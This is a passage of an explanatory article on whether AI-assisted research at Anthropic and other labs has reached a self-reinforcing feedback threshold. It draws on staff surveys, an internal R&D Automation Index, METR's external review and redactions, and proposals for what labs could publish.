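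The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is ln(4)/16 = 1.39/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The fourfold gain and the 16 points match only loosely, because staff reported the gain for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

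An average over 16 points can hide a crossing of the threshold. If the first eight points added nothing and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, recent growth would be 1.39/8 = 0.17, or about 17% a point, which is above the threshold. Growth would also exceed the threshold if the whole gain came in any other stretch of fewer than nine points. A gain concentrated in recent models is plausible, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 (Cunningham et al.).

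They also consider the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate". According to gentic.news, it is the median answer from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a survey by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain were twofold, the average would be about 4% a point, and the recent figure would pass 15% only if the whole gain fell within the last four or five points.

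The fourfold figure also covers only people's tasks, which are one part of research. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* likewise distinguishes faster research labour from faster AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies the total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That gain averages 3% per point, or 6% per point if it all came in the last eight points.

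The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. The threshold would rise if research effort were growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this work made up 5% of research spending and kept growing at that pace, research effort would be growing 4.5-fold a year and the threshold would be 21%. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because nobody outside the companies knows the spending shares, and because their figure for efficiency dates from 2024. In a research note, two of the paper's authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

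Spending data could also help estimate the missing quantity. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues use older data to estimate that one index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. For each point to raise total research effort by 15%, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. They think the actual share is still low, which would put companies well below the threshold. But the 15% to 30% estimate relies on a 2023 study, and it may be that no number of weak AI researchers can replace a strong one on a hard problem.

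A randomised trial would be better evidence than survey answers or budgets. If the output of similar teams typically varies by a factor of about 1.6, a laboratory comparing models one point apart would need about 440 teams on each model to distinguish a gain of 15% a point from one of 9%. With models four points apart, 28 teams on each would be enough. A large company could realistically run the smaller trial, but its result would be an average over four points, so it could still miss a recent crossing of the threshold.

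### Measurements from inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimates that 26% of its work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5.

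A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but the index does not measure R_AI. If the work that Claude leads took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise that work and may reject some of it, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

The index also cannot exceed 100%. Two more doublings would take it past that limit, so its growth must slow soon, even if feedback keeps getting stronger. Its recent growth may exaggerate the change too. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to that level.

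Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to evaluate work that AI produced. If newer models rate such work more generously, the index could rise without any change in the work. Campbell (2026) writes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other laboratories could publish the same measurement and let third parties validate it. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A fixed list makes ratings from different years easier to compare.

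Other figures describe how much AI the companies use. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. At OpenAI, the share of compute used for coding work grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less, since a share cannot exceed 100%. Both companies evidently think the work is worth the computing power, but neither figure measures how much their research improved.

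Figures on output have a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Suppose writing code used to take half an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, while everything else took as long as before. The engineer would then finish about 1.8 times as much work.

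Tests of AI research ability give mixed results. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, AI systems' success rate at reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. In the company's own comparison, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from about 50% for models from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also cite less favourable evidence. Recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. In a study of four attempts at autonomous research, AI systems had trouble both choosing what to do and carrying it out.

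Such tests can show which steps still need people, but not how much AI speeds up research, because a laboratory can assign people to the steps where AI fails. For the same reason, poor results in fully autonomous research are only weak evidence that R_AI is below one.

Tom's Hardware points out that *When AI builds itself* does not break down how much recent progress came from the loop and how much from computing power, data and human research. The article quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the report a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. His description of the evidence is fair, but faster coding under human direction still counts as feedback if it leads to better models sooner.

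### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In a May 2026 review, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Claude had reached the top scores on most of the autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also objected that the argument overlooked a substantial acceleration before full automation.

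Later that year, Anthropic gave METR staff much deeper access. They worked from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training and computing power, benchmark results for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with researchers, according to the German version of METR's summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026). METR's main result, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

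The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and estimated a speed-up factor of about 2, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

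A doubling of the pace is much easier to see than the first year of a loop at E = 1.1. If the old pace was 15 index points a year, doubling it adds another 15 points in a year, while the loop adds less than one. A doubling is also hard to explain by training compute alone. If each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 points, an extra 15 points would take ten times the compute that the trend would provide. At the lower end of METR's interval, twice the trend's compute would be enough, and a company could plausibly buy that much.

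A doubled pace is not enough to tell whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. The table uses the growth equation for AI research and assumes that vσ starts at 1 a year, that there is no delay, and that outside inputs grow just fast enough to keep the pace steady without feedback. Under these assumptions, the entire doubling comes from feedback.

| Path of R_AI | R_AI when the pace reaches twice the baseline |
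|---|---|
| Fixed for long enough that progress has settled | 0.5 |
| Rising from 0 by 0.2 a year | 0.69 |
| Rising from 0 by 0.5 a year | 0.92 |
| Rising from 0 by 1 a year | 1.2 |

The same acceleration is therefore consistent with a loop far below the threshold and with one that has already passed it. The quick rise of Anthropic's R&D Automation Index makes the faster paths more plausible only if feedback has strengthened as the share of work that Claude leads has grown. Observers would need to know how the gain per index point has changed over time to tell these paths apart.

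Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appears to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold concerns the pace of progress, which METR could estimate, rather than R_AI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that development could accelerate further by default.

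### What outsiders can see

Outsiders would have struggled to detect this acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which he thinks made that argument untenable. Public benchmarks mainly cover released models, much as US COVID tests in February 2020 mainly covered travellers.

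The gap between companies' internal AI systems and the ones they release could widen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research skills increasingly for internal use. The most common reason they gave was competition, since a company that sold its best research system would speed up its rivals. Another was limited computing power, because chips that are serving customers can't be used for the company's own research. Others thought companies would release such systems anyway because they need revenue. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these numbers may not represent AI researchers as a whole.

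Insiders have more evidence, but they can't necessarily determine R_AI from it. According to METR's summary, much of the confidential evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Insiders also have a financial interest in the answer. A company may want investors to believe it is progressing quickly and governments to believe it is safe, so a review by people with access and no stake in the result is more credible than the company's own figure.

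Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR warned that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

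### What laboratories would need to publish

AI companies could publish many useful numbers without revealing how they achieve their results. Cunningham and colleagues list data they think companies could feasibly share. The most important unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide research spending, and how much AI contributes to technical advances.

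For the first, companies would have to publish the training compute of their models, since outside estimates have been unreliable since 2024. For the second, they would have to break down their spending into staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. No public data exist on the last item. Total research spending over time would also help if companies published how the prices of chips and labour had changed, so that outsiders could tell whether companies were doing more research or just paying more for it. For the third, companies could report what share of the improvements in a new model came from AI, and how many AI proposals they tested and rejected. That would give the first direct evidence about the share of gains that gets through.

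Cunningham and colleagues also suggest cheap substitutes for trials. A laboratory could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, a shortage of computing power is already limiting the loop. The answers would be opinions, but managers have some experience to draw on because they make such choices regularly.

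Surveys would be more useful if companies repeated them with the same questions, because a constant exaggeration cancels out, as a constant rate of detection does in estimates of R. If staff always overstate their gain by a factor of two and the reported gain rises from twofold to fourfold, the true gain has still doubled. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio between the two reported gains by the rise in the index between the surveys gives a recent figure instead of an average over 16 points. The method fails if the exaggeration grows, for example because staff become more enthusiastic about each new model, so a company would occasionally need to check the answers against a trial.

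How often figures are reported matters as much as what they measure. Annual figures would be too infrequent for a loop whose R_AI was rising by 0.5 a year, because R_AI could go from 0.7 to 1.2 between two reports. Quarterly figures would give three readings in between, though each would be noisier.

Improvements also pass between companies, so even complete data from one company cannot show whether several companies together are above the threshold. To find out, an outside group would need comparable figures from each company and a record of which improvements each had taken from the others.
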